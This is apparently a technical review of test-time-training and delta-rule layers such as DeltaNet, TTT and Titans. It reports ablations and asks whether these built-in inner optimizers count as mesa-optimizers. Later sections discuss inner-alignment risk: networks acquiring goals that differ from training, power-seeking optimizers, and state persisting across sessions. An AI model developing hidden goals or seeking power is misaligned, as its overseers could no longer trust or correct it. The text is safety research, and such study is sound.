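If the inner loop is only an elaborate way of computing linear attention, many of its parts should be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time, training a new model at each stage. A dash marks a change that doesn't apply to a model.

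| Version (each row adds one change) | Language (perplexity) | View synthesis (dB) | Classification (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Update only the memory's last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| No weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | – |
| Single linear layer as memory | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39 |
| Same step size for all tokens | 16.12 | 25.70 | – |
| No momentum | 15.97 | – | – |
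| No Muon | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

The last row is plain linear attention. ViTTT doesn't use Muon, so its last change removes a simpler normalization of the gradient. The best version in all three tasks updates only the last layer and keeps the hidden layers fixed while the model reads. Without weight normalization, this version can process all chunks in parallel. The parallel form made the layer up to four times faster at inference and sped up training of the whole language model by 19%.

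Plain linear attention is only 0.37 points of perplexity worse than the original, but 0.87 points worse than the best version. Removing Muon from the optimizer causes nearly all of the 0.87-point gap. A linear memory with Muon reaches 15.97, almost as good as the best version, so the language model gains little from a deep memory but does gain from Muon. In view synthesis, the deeper memory adds about 0.2 decibels, and Muon makes almost no difference.

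In the language experiments, LaCT's sliding-window attention may hide differences between these memories. Liu and colleagues measured only perplexity and did not test a version with no memory, so their results don't rule this out.

Linear attention falls further behind when it replaces softmax attention in an existing network. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the softmax attention in a trained image classifier with 72.1% accuracy, then fine-tunes the result. Linear attention reached 63.3%, and a TTT layer with a gated network as its memory reached 69.3%. With the inherited weights frozen and only the new parameters trained, the TTT layer still reached 67.3%, while linear attention, which adds no parameters, reached 3.7%. A nonlinear memory is clearly useful in this setting, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helps because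 its steps lower the inner loss.

### What error correction contributes

Comparing the squared error with the dot-product loss shows how much a layer gains from correcting its errors. So far, the gain seems small for average prediction and larger for recall.

In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that differed only in their inner loss. The table gives each model's prediction loss on held-out text.

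| Inner loss | 160M parameters | 410M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.0380 | 2.7949 |
| Dot product | 3.0383 | 2.7938 |
| Root of the mean squared error | 3.0658 | 2.8041 |
| Absolute error | 3.2665 | 2.9727 |

The first two perform almost equally well. The absolute error does much worse, and Tang and colleagues attribute this to its gradient, which keeps the sign of each error but not its size. The loss thus matters because of the writes it produces, but correcting errors brought no advantage here. Recall tests on larger models were inconclusive. The squared error scored higher with 1.45 billion parameters (35.0% to 33.0%) and lower with 410 million (21.9% to 23.3%).

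The small step size may help explain the tie. Tang and colleagues started training with inner steps of about 0.001, and at such sizes the two losses produce nearly the same writes, as the first rows of the table of repeated writes show. They also computed gradients only once per 256 tokens, so each correction didn't account for the most recent writes. When they started with steps near 1 and no forget gate, the squared error did much worse than the dot product in the smaller model, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.24. Large steps can overshoot and make the memory unstable with the squared error, but not with the dot-product loss.

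Hu measured how much error correction contributes to trained TTT-Linear models, which have no attention layers that could compensate for changes to the memory. One intervention removed the memory's output from the inner gradient, and another froze the memory. Hu tested the models on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Model | Unchanged | Memory's answer removed | Memory frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
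| TTT-Linear, 760M | 12.77 | 13.15 | 54.18 |
| TTT-Linear, 1.3B | 11.34 | 11.68 | 50.56 |

Freezing the memory more than quadruples perplexity, so the models depend heavily on their inner updates. Removing the correction raises perplexity by only about 3%, and rescaling the remaining gradient to its original length hardly changes that increase.

The normalization in TTT-Linear partly explains why the effect is so small. The layer normalizes the memory's output before comparing the result, y, with the target v. At the start of training, this gives every y nearly the same length. The squared error |y − v|² equals |y|² + |v|² − 2y·v, so only the last term can change, and the layer in effect begins with a dot-product loss. Error correction appears only once the network has learned to scale some dimensions of the output more than others. In the trained models, the error-correcting part of the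 gradient was on average about a quarter as large as the whole. The rest still depends on the memory through the normalization, so the intervention may not have removed all error correction. Hu did not test whether the models could replace an outdated fact with a new one, which is where correction should matter most.

In ParaTTT, removing the delta-rule correction hurt recall much more than perplexity. Its approximate method can compute the hidden layer's writes either additively or with this correction. In the 340-million-parameter model, switching to additive writes raised perplexity only from 25.46 to 25.62, but fact retrieval fell from 41.9% to 28.4%, and the score for finding hidden items in 4,000-token texts fell from 32.6% to 7.2%.

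In deep memories, gradients that reflect earlier writes don't always help. In *DeltaTTT*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a LaCT-style model with 0.5 billion parameters. The first computed each gradient at the current memory, as gradient descent requires. The second computed every gradient at the starting memory, ignoring earlier writes, yet it was better at finding a single hidden item, averaging 37.9% across three tests against 28.3% for the first. Its lead came entirely from one test, where it scored 90.9% against 44.9%. The first version did better on the other two, by 28.1% to 15.8% and 11.8% to 7.0%.

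Li and colleagues suspect that a deep memory is hard to fit in a single pass over the text. When they fitted separate memories to keys and values from a trained Transformer, a linear memory could reach a lower error than a two-layer network after one pass, and the two-layer network did better only after more passes. So they gave each layer of the memory its own delta rule. The first layer learns to predict the value from the key, and the second learns to predict the same value from the first layer's output.

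This raised the average score for finding hidden items to 50.5%. Some of the gain may come from updating after every token instead of every 512, but a DeltaNet with a learned starting memory, which also updates after every token, scored 40.5% in the same architecture. So for recall, it seems to help to have an inner problem that one pass can solve well.

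## Whether a built-in optimizer is a mesa-optimizer

Whether a layer with an inner loop counts as a "mesa-optimizer" depends on what the loop adjusts, what objective it follows and how much of the loop was learned in training. The table compares the main designs on these points. For contrast, the last row describes a Transformer that has no built-in inner loop but learned to perform gradient descent by training on regression problems.

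| Design | What the loop adjusts | Inner objective | Who chose its form | What training fills in | Steps | When the state is erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Memory matrix | Match between the memory's answer and the value (dot product) | Researchers recognized it afterwards | Keys, values, queries | One per token | At the next text |
| DeltaNet | Memory matrix | Squared error of the memory's answer | Designers | Keys, values, queries, step sizes | One per token | At the next text |
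| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | Weights of a small model | Squared error of the memory's answer | Designers | The same, plus starting weights | One per token, in batches of 16 | At the next text |
| Titans | Weights of a small network, and their momentum | Squared error of the memory's answer | Designers | Keys, values, queries, step sizes, gates | One per token, in chunks | At the next text |
| MesaNet | Memory matrix, by way of a corrected query | Squared error over the whole text, plus a penalty on large weights | Designers | Keys, values, queries, gates, penalty strength | Up to 30 per token | At the next text |
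| Hopfield attention | A state that starts at the query | Energy, which is low near stored patterns | Researchers, after attention was already in use | Patterns and queries | Usually one | After each read |
| TTT-E2E | Some of the network's MLPs | Prediction loss on the latest chunk of text | Designers | Starting weights and all fixed layers | One per 1,000 tokens | At the next text |
| Transformer that learned gradient descent | Its activations | Squared error on examples in the prompt | Training | The whole algorithm | About one per layer | After each prompt |

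### Layers as regression

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive most of these layers from a single problem. The layer looks for a function m that returns the right value for every key so far, by minimizing

½ Σ γᵢ|vᵢ − m(kᵢ)|²

The layer then outputs m(q) for the query q. Designers choose the weights γᵢ, the family of functions for m, and the minimization algorithm. In their basic forms, linear attention, DeltaNet and the Mesa layer all use a matrix for m and weight every pair equally, so they differ mainly in the algorithm. Linear attention takes one gradient step on all the pairs at once from an empty memory, DeltaNet takes one step per token from the previous memory, and the Mesa layer computes the minimum. TTT layers replace the matrix with other models, such as neural networks.

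Softmax attention also fits this scheme. Suppose γᵢ is larger for keys that resemble the query, and m is restricted to a constant c. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives c = Σγᵢvᵢ / Σγᵢ, which is the weighted average that attention returns. The match is exact if all keys and queries have length one, because the softmax weights then depend only on the distance between each key and the query. On this account, attention solves a small regression problem exactly for every query.

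The Hopfield account of attention falls outside the framework because its energy contains no target values and its loop updates the query instead of fitting a function. A single Hopfield update equals the weighted average above, with the keys serving as values. But a second update starts from a new state, which changes the weights γᵢ, so it solves a different regression problem instead of improving the solution to the first. TTT-E2E doesn't fit either, because its inner loss has no keys or values and it learns from the tokens themselves.

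### Search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for possibilities that score high on an explicit objective, and they count gradient descent as a search through parameters. By that standard, a TTT layer searches through possible memories as it reads a text. A single gradient step is a weaker case, because it follows a slope without comparing alternatives. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described search as looking over a large space of things and selecting among them by some criterion. MesaNet's solver is closer to this description than a single step is, because it improves its answer repeatedly and can stop once the remaining error is small enough.

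The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* points out that a gradient step on a linear model is just a linear transformation. The delta rule, for example, multiplies the memory by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and adds βvkᵀ. This update looks nothing like a search. However, the same formula describes the ordinary training of a linear model, one example at a time, which Hubinger and colleagues would count as optimization. The point is therefore an argument against calling a single step a search, but not against calling a long series of steps one.

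Hubinger and colleagues also suggest measuring optimization by how many times a process halves the space of remaining possibilities. We can apply this roughly to a single write. Suppose the memory's output for a key of length one could be anywhere between 0 and 8, and the new value is 6. A delta write with β = 0.5 moves every possible output halfway to 6, so the output now lies between 3 and 7, a range half as wide. An additive write shifts the range to between 6 and 14 without narrowing it. By this measure, the delta rule optimizes and linear attention doesn't. The measure is crude, though, because a forget gate also narrows the range, whether or not it brings the output closer to the right value.

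The 2019 definition is also difficult to apply because it mentions searching for outputs, plans and policies, whereas a DeltaNet layer searches for a good memory, and the rest of the network determines how that memory's outputs are used. Kimi K3 has 6,624 separate delta-rule memories, and none of their inner losses scores the model's final output. In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, one participant objected that a network can contain an optimizer without being one. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term to the whole network if it carries out an optimization process, but they don't specify how much of its behaviour that process must determine. TTT-E2E is a clearer case than DeltaNet because its inner loss scores the whole network's predictions.

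### An explicit objective

The objective must also be explicitly represented in the system. This condition is hard to apply to linear attention, because any memory that is updated only by addition can be described as an optimizer. If a layer adds a matrix A to its memory S, and A doesn't depend on S, the update is a gradient step on the loss −Σ AᵢⱼSᵢⱼ. The dot-product loss is this formula with A = vkᵀ.

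Linear attention is also a gradient step on the squared error, if the step starts from an empty memory. Softmax attention likewise has two objectives, the Hopfield energy and the regression loss above. When the same computation fits two objectives, it is hard to argue that either is explicitly represented. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* makes a similar criticism of a paper that rewrote attention as starting weights plus a "meta-gradient update", because under that relabelling every Transformer performs gradient descent by definition.

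The delta rule has a better claim to being a mesa-optimizer. The layer computes the error v − Sk at every token, and its write shrinks to zero as the error does. Wang and colleagues show that even with a forget gate, a Gated DeltaNet update is, after a change of variables, an exact gradient step on the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With a forget gate of 0.9 and a write strength of 0.5, the equivalent step has size 0.45, a penalty strength of about 0.22 and a target 11% larger than the value the layer computed. The penalty and target change with the gates at each token, so the layer has an inner objective, but it differs from the squared error on the layer's own values.

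The gradient-ascent experiment by Liu and colleagues affects this condition most. Their dot-product layers worked about as well when the inner loop raised its loss as when it lowered it. A layer that raises a loss is still formally an optimizer, because it minimizes the negative of that loss. But if a network can work equally well with either sign, the loss in the layer's code is a poor guide to what the layer does for the network.

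This also weakens the usual reason for caring about an inner objective. On AXRP, Hubinger argued that a criterion used to select among many possibilities becomes "an objective of sorts", because the selection shapes the output. In a dot-product layer, the learned values shape the output, and whether the loop raises or lowers the loss is a convention that training can adapt to. Hubinger's argument still applies to layers with a squared-error loss, where flipping the sign of the values can't undo a switch from lowering the loss to raising it.

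### Whether training found the optimizer

In a footnote to their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish built-in optimizers from learned ones, and use built-in systems to illustrate what a learned optimizer might look like. TreeQN has tree search built in, but they imagine an ordinary deep Q-network, which does not, learning a similar algorithm. The Universal Planning Network has gradient descent built in. They suggest that a similar agent could learn everything, including the optimization steps, since recurrent networks have learned optimization algorithms in other research.

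They make the same distinction for board games. The best programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 combined a handwritten tree search with learned heuristics. They argue that if plain training could produce a network that played as well, the network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. They also suggest that "hard-coded optimization", in which training provides the objective but not the algorithm, might make mesa-optimizers less useful. That suggestion makes sense only if hard-coded optimizers are not themselves mesa-optimizers, which one of the paper's authors confirmed in an online discussion.

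An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the inner loop of these layers doesn't depend on training. They had layers with no learned parameters predict each vector in a sequence of 256 from the earlier ones. The rule that generated the sequence changed after the first quarter. Softmax attention adapted quickly, while exact least squares kept making large errors because it couldn't discount the old data. Linear attention did worst because it doesn't account for the overlap between keys. Even without training, all the layers solved the regression problem in some form, though not equally well.

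Training decides how much a network uses the loop, since it could set the step size close to zero or teach later layers to ignore the memory. Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a model performing optimization because it is useful for the task, and training may keep a built-in loop active for the same reason. Trained models vary greatly in how much they rely on the loop. TTT-Linear models depend heavily on their inner updates, whereas a Universal Test-Time Training model, which also has attention, predicted text almost as well without its inner updates.

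The definition has a reason for requiring that training find the optimizer. Hubinger explained on AXRP that it looks at a model's internals because he and his coauthors wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Behaviour alone can't show whether training has produced one, since a model that searches and a model with a collection of heuristics may act identically throughout training. If the loop is built in, reading the architecture is enough to show that the model contains an optimizer.

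### Learned targets in a fixed loss

One reader of the 2019 paper had expected that only the objective must be learned, and asked whether the optimization algorithm must be too. Someone replied that hard-coding the algorithm gives programmers more access to the learned objective, because it is unclear which weights represent the objective in a fully learned optimizer. The reply didn't settle the definition. Requiring only the objective to be learned would matter for these layers, because in most of them people write the form of the loss and training supplies its content.

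Suppose a token's vector is (3, 5) and the layer uses the squared error. If the key matrix picks out the first number and the value matrix picks out the second, the memory learns to return 5 when given 3. If both matrices pick out the first number, it learns to return its input. If the value matrix is zero, it learns to return 0, which erases whatever it had stored under that key. The designers wrote the same loss in all three cases, but the slow weights determined whether minimizing it made the memory associate, copy or erase.

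Wang and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a text contains "Hakuna Matata" and later "Hakuna" again. To predict the next word, the memory should have stored "Matata" under "Hakuna". If the key and the value both come from the same word, the memory only learns to return the word it is given. A short convolution over the keys, like the one in Titans, can prevent this. If it learns a weight of 0 for the current token and 1 for the previous one, each word is stored under the word before it, so the inner task changes from reconstructing words to predicting what follows them.

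Single layers of this kind were trained to recall pairs of tokens, using 64-dimensional keys. With 64 pairs, linear attention solved the task perfectly at every sequence length. With 128 pairs it no longer could, but a layer that solved least squares exactly still succeeded. The algorithm determined how many pairs the memory could hold, but training had to produce pairs that were useful to store.

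If the only requirement is that the objective be learned, a DeltaNet partly qualifies as a mesa-optimizer. Its programmers specified a squared error but not what the memory should return for each key. TTT-E2E doesn't qualify, because its targets are the actual next tokens. Training supplies its starting weights and fixed layers but doesn't affect which predictions count as correct. The search criterion gave the opposite ranking, with TTT-E2E as the clearer case because its loss scores the network's own output.

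### The dispute over retargeting

In 2022, members of the forum LessWrong argued over whether the small Transformers in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* were mesa-optimizers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found that a single linear attention layer trained on regression problems learns to take a gradient step, and their abstract states that trained Transformers "become mesa-optimizers". The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes the commenter davidad, who called the work strong evidence "that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

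It also quotes an objection from the commenter nostalgebraist, who distinguished between a program that can take the derivative of any function and a program that computes one formula, which happens to be the derivative of some function. The Transformers were the second kind. They took gradient steps on the squared error and could not switch to another loss, such as the absolute error. Nostalgebraist argued that calling such a program an optimizer makes the word meaningless, because any program maximizes some function. One can always choose a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does.

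The post's author thought it reasonable to require that an optimizer accept different objectives, but was unsure where to draw the line. For example, it isn't clear whether a Transformer would meet this requirement if the prompt, or a change to one internal parameter, could switch it between three losses. It also isn't clear how much of a circuit can change before it becomes a different circuit. The author suggested that there may be no sharp boundary, as with "agent" and other terms in the field.

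DeltaNet faces the same objection as the Transformers. Its code contains the formula β(v − Sk)kᵀ and nothing that takes derivatives. It can fit different data when given different values, but so could the Transformers, so this can't be the flexibility that nostalgebraist had in mind. The layer also can't imitate another loss by changing its values. Suppose the memory returns 2 for a key of length one and the correct value is 6. Squared error gives a step of 4β, and absolute error gives a step of β. To get the smaller step, the layer would have to use 3 as its value instead of 6, or 5 if the memory returned 4. The right substitute depends on what the memory holds, but the layer computes the value before it reads the memory.

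Other built-in optimizers are more flexible. TTT-E2E obtains its step by backpropagation, so a programmer, though not the model itself, could substitute another differentiable loss without rewriting the rest of the inner loop. Yaad, one of the Miras layers, comes close to the hypothetical case with one internal parameter. It computes from each token the threshold at which its loss changes from squared to linear, so the text can influence how the layer treats large errors. The choice is limited to one family of losses, but it shows that a model can have a partial ability to change its objective.

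The dispute also shows that the learned and built-in cases overlap. A linear attention layer always takes a gradient step on its keys and values, even before training. Wang and colleagues accordingly separate mesa-optimization, in which a model learns to solve an auxiliary problem, from cases where the architecture already performs the optimization, and they put linear attention in the second group. In the single-layer experiments, the model learned only how to turn the examples in the prompt into suitable keys and values, which a DeltaNet also learns in training. Anyone who calls the single-layer Transformer a mesa-optimizer therefore has little reason not to call a DeltaNet one.

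The evidence for learned optimization in other Transformers depends less on the architecture but is also less certain. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* accepts the result for a single linear layer. For deeper linear networks, it notes that the match was imperfect until von Oswald and colleagues replaced plain gradient descent with a modified algorithm that has an adjustable parameter. With softmax attention, the match was close but not exact. The post also objects that the models were trained specifically on regression, whereas language models learn to use examples in a prompt without being trained for it directly.

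### Objectives about data and objectives about the world

Another participant in the forum dispute argued that the Transformers' objective made them uninteresting as mesa-optimizers. Much of the worry about optimizers, such as that they would seek power as a means to other ends, assumes that they evaluate the real-world consequences of their outputs. An optimizer that fits a small model to the numbers in a prompt doesn't evaluate those consequences.

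The reply was that the 2019 definition has no such requirement, and that adding one would exclude gradient descent itself. The objector accepted that the Transformers were optimizers but maintained that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize. Another commenter agreed that these Transformers don't pursue consequences, but thought they mattered because they rebut the claim that training is unlikely to find an internal optimizer at all. Training might still favour optimizers that fit data over those that pursue effects in the world.

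Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They worried most about optimizers whose objectives extend to the real world. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they acknowledged that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Their definition is therefore deliberately broader than the class of systems they feared.

All the built-in objectives in the table are about data. A DeltaNet's loss depends only on its memory and the current key and value, and a Hopfield energy depends only on the stored patterns and the state. TTT-E2E comes closest to having an effect on its own data, since it also learns from text it generates. But its inner gradient holds that text fixed and doesn't account for how different words would have changed what came next, so the inner loop doesn't steer the model towards writing more predictable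 text.

Built-in layers also lack the significance that the last commenter saw in the Transformers. People designed the optimizer in a DeltaNet, so it can't show that training finds optimizers. At most, the success of such layers suggests that an inner optimizer can be useful for predicting text, which is one reason training might produce one.

### The verdict under each definition

| Requirement | DeltaNet and TTT layers | TTT-E2E | Transformer that learned gradient descent |
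|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by an explicit objective | Yes, if a series of gradient steps counts as search | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if a fixed formula counts as an objective |
| Training found the algorithm | No | No | Yes, but linear attention already contains the gradient step |
| Training found the objective | Partly | No | Yes |
| Can switch to another objective | No | Only if a programmer changes the loss | No |
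| Objective concerns effects in the world | No | No | No |

Under the 2019 definitions, most built-in layers are at least arguably optimizers, but none is a mesa-optimizer. If only the objective has to be learned, the layers with learned keys and values partly qualify as mesa-optimizers. The tests of retargeting and effects in the world don't distinguish the built-in layers from the learned ones, because the built-in layers and the Transformers in the dispute fail both.

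Some researchers have proposed categories that don't depend on who wrote the algorithm. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, describes systems whose inner algorithm people write by hand but whose goals form during use. The algorithm would learn a model of the world and make plans, while another process steered it towards the right goals with rewards or other signals. Byrnes argues that these systems also have an inner alignment problem, because their goals can differ from what the signals were meant to reward. Programmers might be unable to write a goal about paperclips, for example, directly into the source code, because the system would first have to learn what a paperclip is.

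Key-value layers partly resemble this, because their designers can't list in advance what is worth remembering in a text, so they write the algorithm and leave the keys and values to training. But the layers don't plan, and their memory resets with each text, whereas Byrnes imagines a system that learns continuously over one very long run. Byrnes also uses "optimizer" for systems that pursue goals with foresight at least some of the time, which the inner loops in the table don't do.

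Vladimir Mikulik and Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later disagreed about how much the search matters. In forum comments collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik was willing to drop the claim that advanced systems are well described as optimizers. His central claim was that a system's own goals will generally differ from the reward it was trained on. In the same exchanges, Hubinger still used "mesa-optimizer" only for something that mechanistically implements search. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wanted people to worry less about systems with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function, and more about any system that behaves as if it had a different goal from the one in training.

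On Mikulik's and Shah's view, a built-in inner loop is weak evidence of whether a network is dangerous. A network of DeltaNet layers might acquire a goal its training was not meant to produce, but so might one that uses only softmax attention. In both cases the goal would have to come from how the slow weights shape the whole network's behaviour, and the squared error that a DeltaNet layer reduces on each key and value would not reveal it.

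## How built-in optimization could change the risks

An inner loop that isn't itself a mesa-optimizer could still affect how likely training is to produce one elsewhere in the network, and how easily people could notice it. When von Oswald and colleagues published the Mesa layer in 2023, readers on LessWrong disagreed about this. One thought it was better to understand and engineer mesa-optimization than to "have it mysteriously emerge". Another expected that adding the optimizer deliberately would probably prevent the feared failure in which a machine turns against humans. A third, who admitted to not fully understanding such layers yet, doubted that they would give designers much control over what a network ends up optimizing for. A fourth joked that capabilities researchers had finally built what Hubinger's paper offered as a cautionary tale. None of them had experiments to support their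 views, and few exist even now.

### Whether a built-in optimizer replaces a learned one

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded optimization might make mesa-optimizers less useful, because the rest of the network would have less optimizing left to do. This gives some basis for the hope that building in an optimizer deliberately prevents one from arising by accident.

They explain the appeal of learned optimizers with a simple model. Training can apply a limited amount of optimization, P, measured in bits, or halvings of the space of possibilities. If a task contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy, training can spend only P/N bits on each. An optimizer inside the network contributes its full x bits in every situation, but training must first spend f(x) bits to find it. The total for each situation is

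(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and training must use 300 bits to find an optimizer that contributes 20 bits. Suppose also that designers can build in another optimizer that contributes 20 bits, without using any of training's bits, and that the two contributions add together.

| Kinds of situation | No inner optimizer | Learned only | Built-in only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 120 | 110 |
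| 100 | 10 | 27 | 30 | 47 |

The learned optimizer is worthwhile only in the more varied task, which is why the 2019 paper predicts that varied tasks will favour mesa-optimization. But the learned optimizer adds 17 bits there whether or not the network has a built-in one. A built-in optimizer would make the learned one less useful only if both did the same work and the task needed a limited amount of optimization, say 30 bits.

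A delta-rule layer never compares possible actions, so adding one probably doesn't change how much a network would benefit from planning. The layer could more plausibly replace the learned gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found in small Transformers, since a single Mesa layer took the place of several attention layers in their experiments. But safety researchers worry least about that kind of learned optimizer.

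The chess engine Leela Chess Zero provides evidence about a built-in optimizer that does plan. It chooses moves with a handwritten tree search, guided by a neural network that suggests promising moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied this network without the search. According to the summary in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the network represents expected future moves. Altering its activations at the squares of those moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of move, and simple probes could predict the third move of a winning line from its activations.

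So a handwritten search doesn't necessarily stop a network from learning to look ahead. This was not a controlled test, however, because nobody trained a matching network without the search. The search may have encouraged look-ahead, because the network was trained to predict how often the search visited each move. The search also runs outside the network, so the network can't consult it while computing a suggestion. No experiment has compared how much optimization language models learn with and without an inner-loop layer.

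### Building larger processes from optimization steps

Built-in steps could also make a learned optimizer easier to find. Training improves a network gradually, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can miss a good algorithm if the partial versions perform badly. A network whose layers already take gradient steps starts with part of any algorithm made of many such steps. If the learned optimizer in the example therefore required 100 bits instead of 300, it would gain 10 bits in the less varied task instead of losing 10. Built-in optimization could therefore make mesa-optimization less likely by replacing a learned optimizer, or more likely by supplying its parts.

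Attention layers can combine their steps in this way. In *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026), a stack of eight softmax attention layers, with weights set by hand so that each layer would take one gradient step, closely matched eight steps. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) found that trained stacks of linear attention can go beyond plain gradient descent. On regression problems, they learned something like momentum and adjusted their steps to how noisy the data was, although nobody had built in either technique.

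*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to predicting rewards. Temporal-difference learning estimates the total future reward from a state by comparing the estimate with the next reward plus the estimate for the following state. If the memory S returns these estimates, k and k′ are the keys of the two states, r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards, the update is

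S ← S + β(r + γSk′ − Sk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule with r + γSk′ as its target. A single DeltaNet layer can't form that target because it computes its values before it reads its memory. A later layer could, however, use an earlier layer's output. Estimating future reward is closer to planning than storing associations is, but the basic method only predicts how well a given way of behaving will turn out and doesn't choose actions.

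Designers have also started to combine the built-in writes on purpose. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) use a model that mixes attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. When the attention window fills, the model runs its layers over the same text several times, updating the fast weights on every pass, and then clears attention's stored keys and values. Each write still follows the gated delta rule, but the outer loop trains the whole series of passes to improve later predictions. Lee and colleagues note that the combined update need not be a gradient step on any fixed objective.

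One test used four strings of 24 bits and a fixed rule for computing each string's next state from its current one. After the strings had left the attention window, the model had to give the first bit each string would have several steps later. The ordinary model got worse as the number of steps rose, even though it had no more to remember. Extra passes helped, and across the experiments they helped most on problems that needed the deepest reasoning. Since the model then answered in a single pass, its fast weights probably held partly computed results as well as a record of the text.

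These studies show that simple steps can combine to produce better learning and deeper computation. None found a network that had combined delta-rule writes into a search over plans.

### Reading the objective from the code

A built-in loss is visible in the layer's code, unlike the objective of a learned optimizer. One LessWrong commenter speculated that if a model builds an internal training set from its input, researchers might use this kind of knowledge to edit that set directly and remove a tendency to seek power.

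A DeltaNet layer's internal training set consists of its keys and values. These vectors are easy to find but harder to understand, because they are learned and nobody specified what they mean.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tried to interpret individual writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of recurring components and describes each internal state as a combination of a few of them. Each component is an outer product, like a delta-rule write. One component appears at punctuation next to list numbers, and another at fragments of newly introduced names. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, replacing a real write with the best-matching component changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did.

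Young also derived a formula for how a small write changes the score of a possible next token. It multiplies the fraction of the write that the forget gates have left, the match between the write's address and the current query, and the match between the write's content and the token's output vector. If half the write remains and the matches are 0.8 and 2, the score rises by 0.8. For the components tested, the formula typically explained 98% of the variation in measured effects. It ignores later delta-rule corrections, so it works best when later keys barely overlap with the write's address.

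This is a fairly detailed account of single writes, but only in a small model. On the 4-billion-parameter version, the replacement test did no better than chance. The dictionary is also unstable, since fewer than 1% of its components reappeared when Young retrained it from a different random start.

Even when we know what a write stores, we may also not know what the layer does for the rest of the network. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, a softmax attention layer looks up the answer, but three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it determine which entry it looks up. When Zeng and colleagues inserted the output of these three layers from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. The same swap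 at any other group of Gated DeltaNet layers had no effect. Transplanting the three layers' memory also redirected the lookup.

The role of these layers in guiding what another layer looks up can't be inferred from their inner loss. Nor does it depend on the form of that loss, since layers with different inner objectives can do the same job. The Granite 4.0 models use Mamba-2 layers, which write additively and don't correct errors. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the equivalent layers in Granite with those from Qwen, leaving both models' weights unchanged, accuracy returned to between 92% and 94%.

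Other tools trace a model's answer back to its prompt. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a given response with and without certain words in the prompt. It then works backwards through the attention layers and every memory update to divide the difference among those words. On 48 questions that require combining facts, it ranked the sentences of the text by their contribution to Qwen3.5-9B's response. The top-ranked sentences, which made up at most 30% of the text, included all the necessary facts in 95.8% of cases, compared with 58.3% for an earlier method.

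The method was much weaker when a prompt required eight items at once, with the top 10% of words covering only 14.6% of the relevant text. Such a tool can show that a model relied on a particular sentence, which would help in investigating a suspicious answer. It doesn't show what goal, if any, the model was pursuing when it used that sentence.

Correctly identifying an algorithm inside a network may not be enough to predict what the network will do. Sandmann and colleagues identified 8,648 chess positions in which the middle layers of Leela's network find the winning move but the final layers choose another. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the later layers favored safer moves. Steering the network against this bias recovered the winning move in 71.7% of cases. Similarly, someone who fully understood a built-in optimizer would still need to know how later layers use its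 output.

### Memory that outlasts a text

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that storing information makes mesa-optimizers more likely. A network has limited time to compute each output, but it can spread a long optimization over many outputs if it can save intermediate results. In 2019 they described a network that also kept its state from one episode to the next, and called such an architecture "completely hypothetical".

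Within a single text, inner-loop layers don't obviously add to this risk, since softmax attention already stores a key and value for every token. A memory shared between layers, as in Universal Test-Time Training, may matter more, because an early layer can read a result that a late layer stored. Lee and colleagues showed with repeated passes that saved state can extend a computation, but their fast weights return to zero before each new sequence, as in most designs covered so far.

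Newer systems carry information between sessions. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) presents CLAM, in which a separate network processes each session with a user and produces a small set of changes to the language model's weights. This network also keeps an internal state from session to session. This is close to the scenario in the 2019 paper, because the state survives the end of an episode and a learned process controls how it is updated. CLAM makes each update in a single pass, without gradient steps. In the paper's experiments, methods that used gradient steps got worse as the history grew, partly because they overfitted the early sessions.

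*Route to Remember* (2026) tested how much such memories retain by training information from past sessions into a model's weights. The resulting model scored 59.9% on questions about the sessions, compared with 51.9% for the original model with written notes in its prompt. The advantage was greatest for recent sessions, and looking up stored text worked better for anything more than about twenty sessions old.

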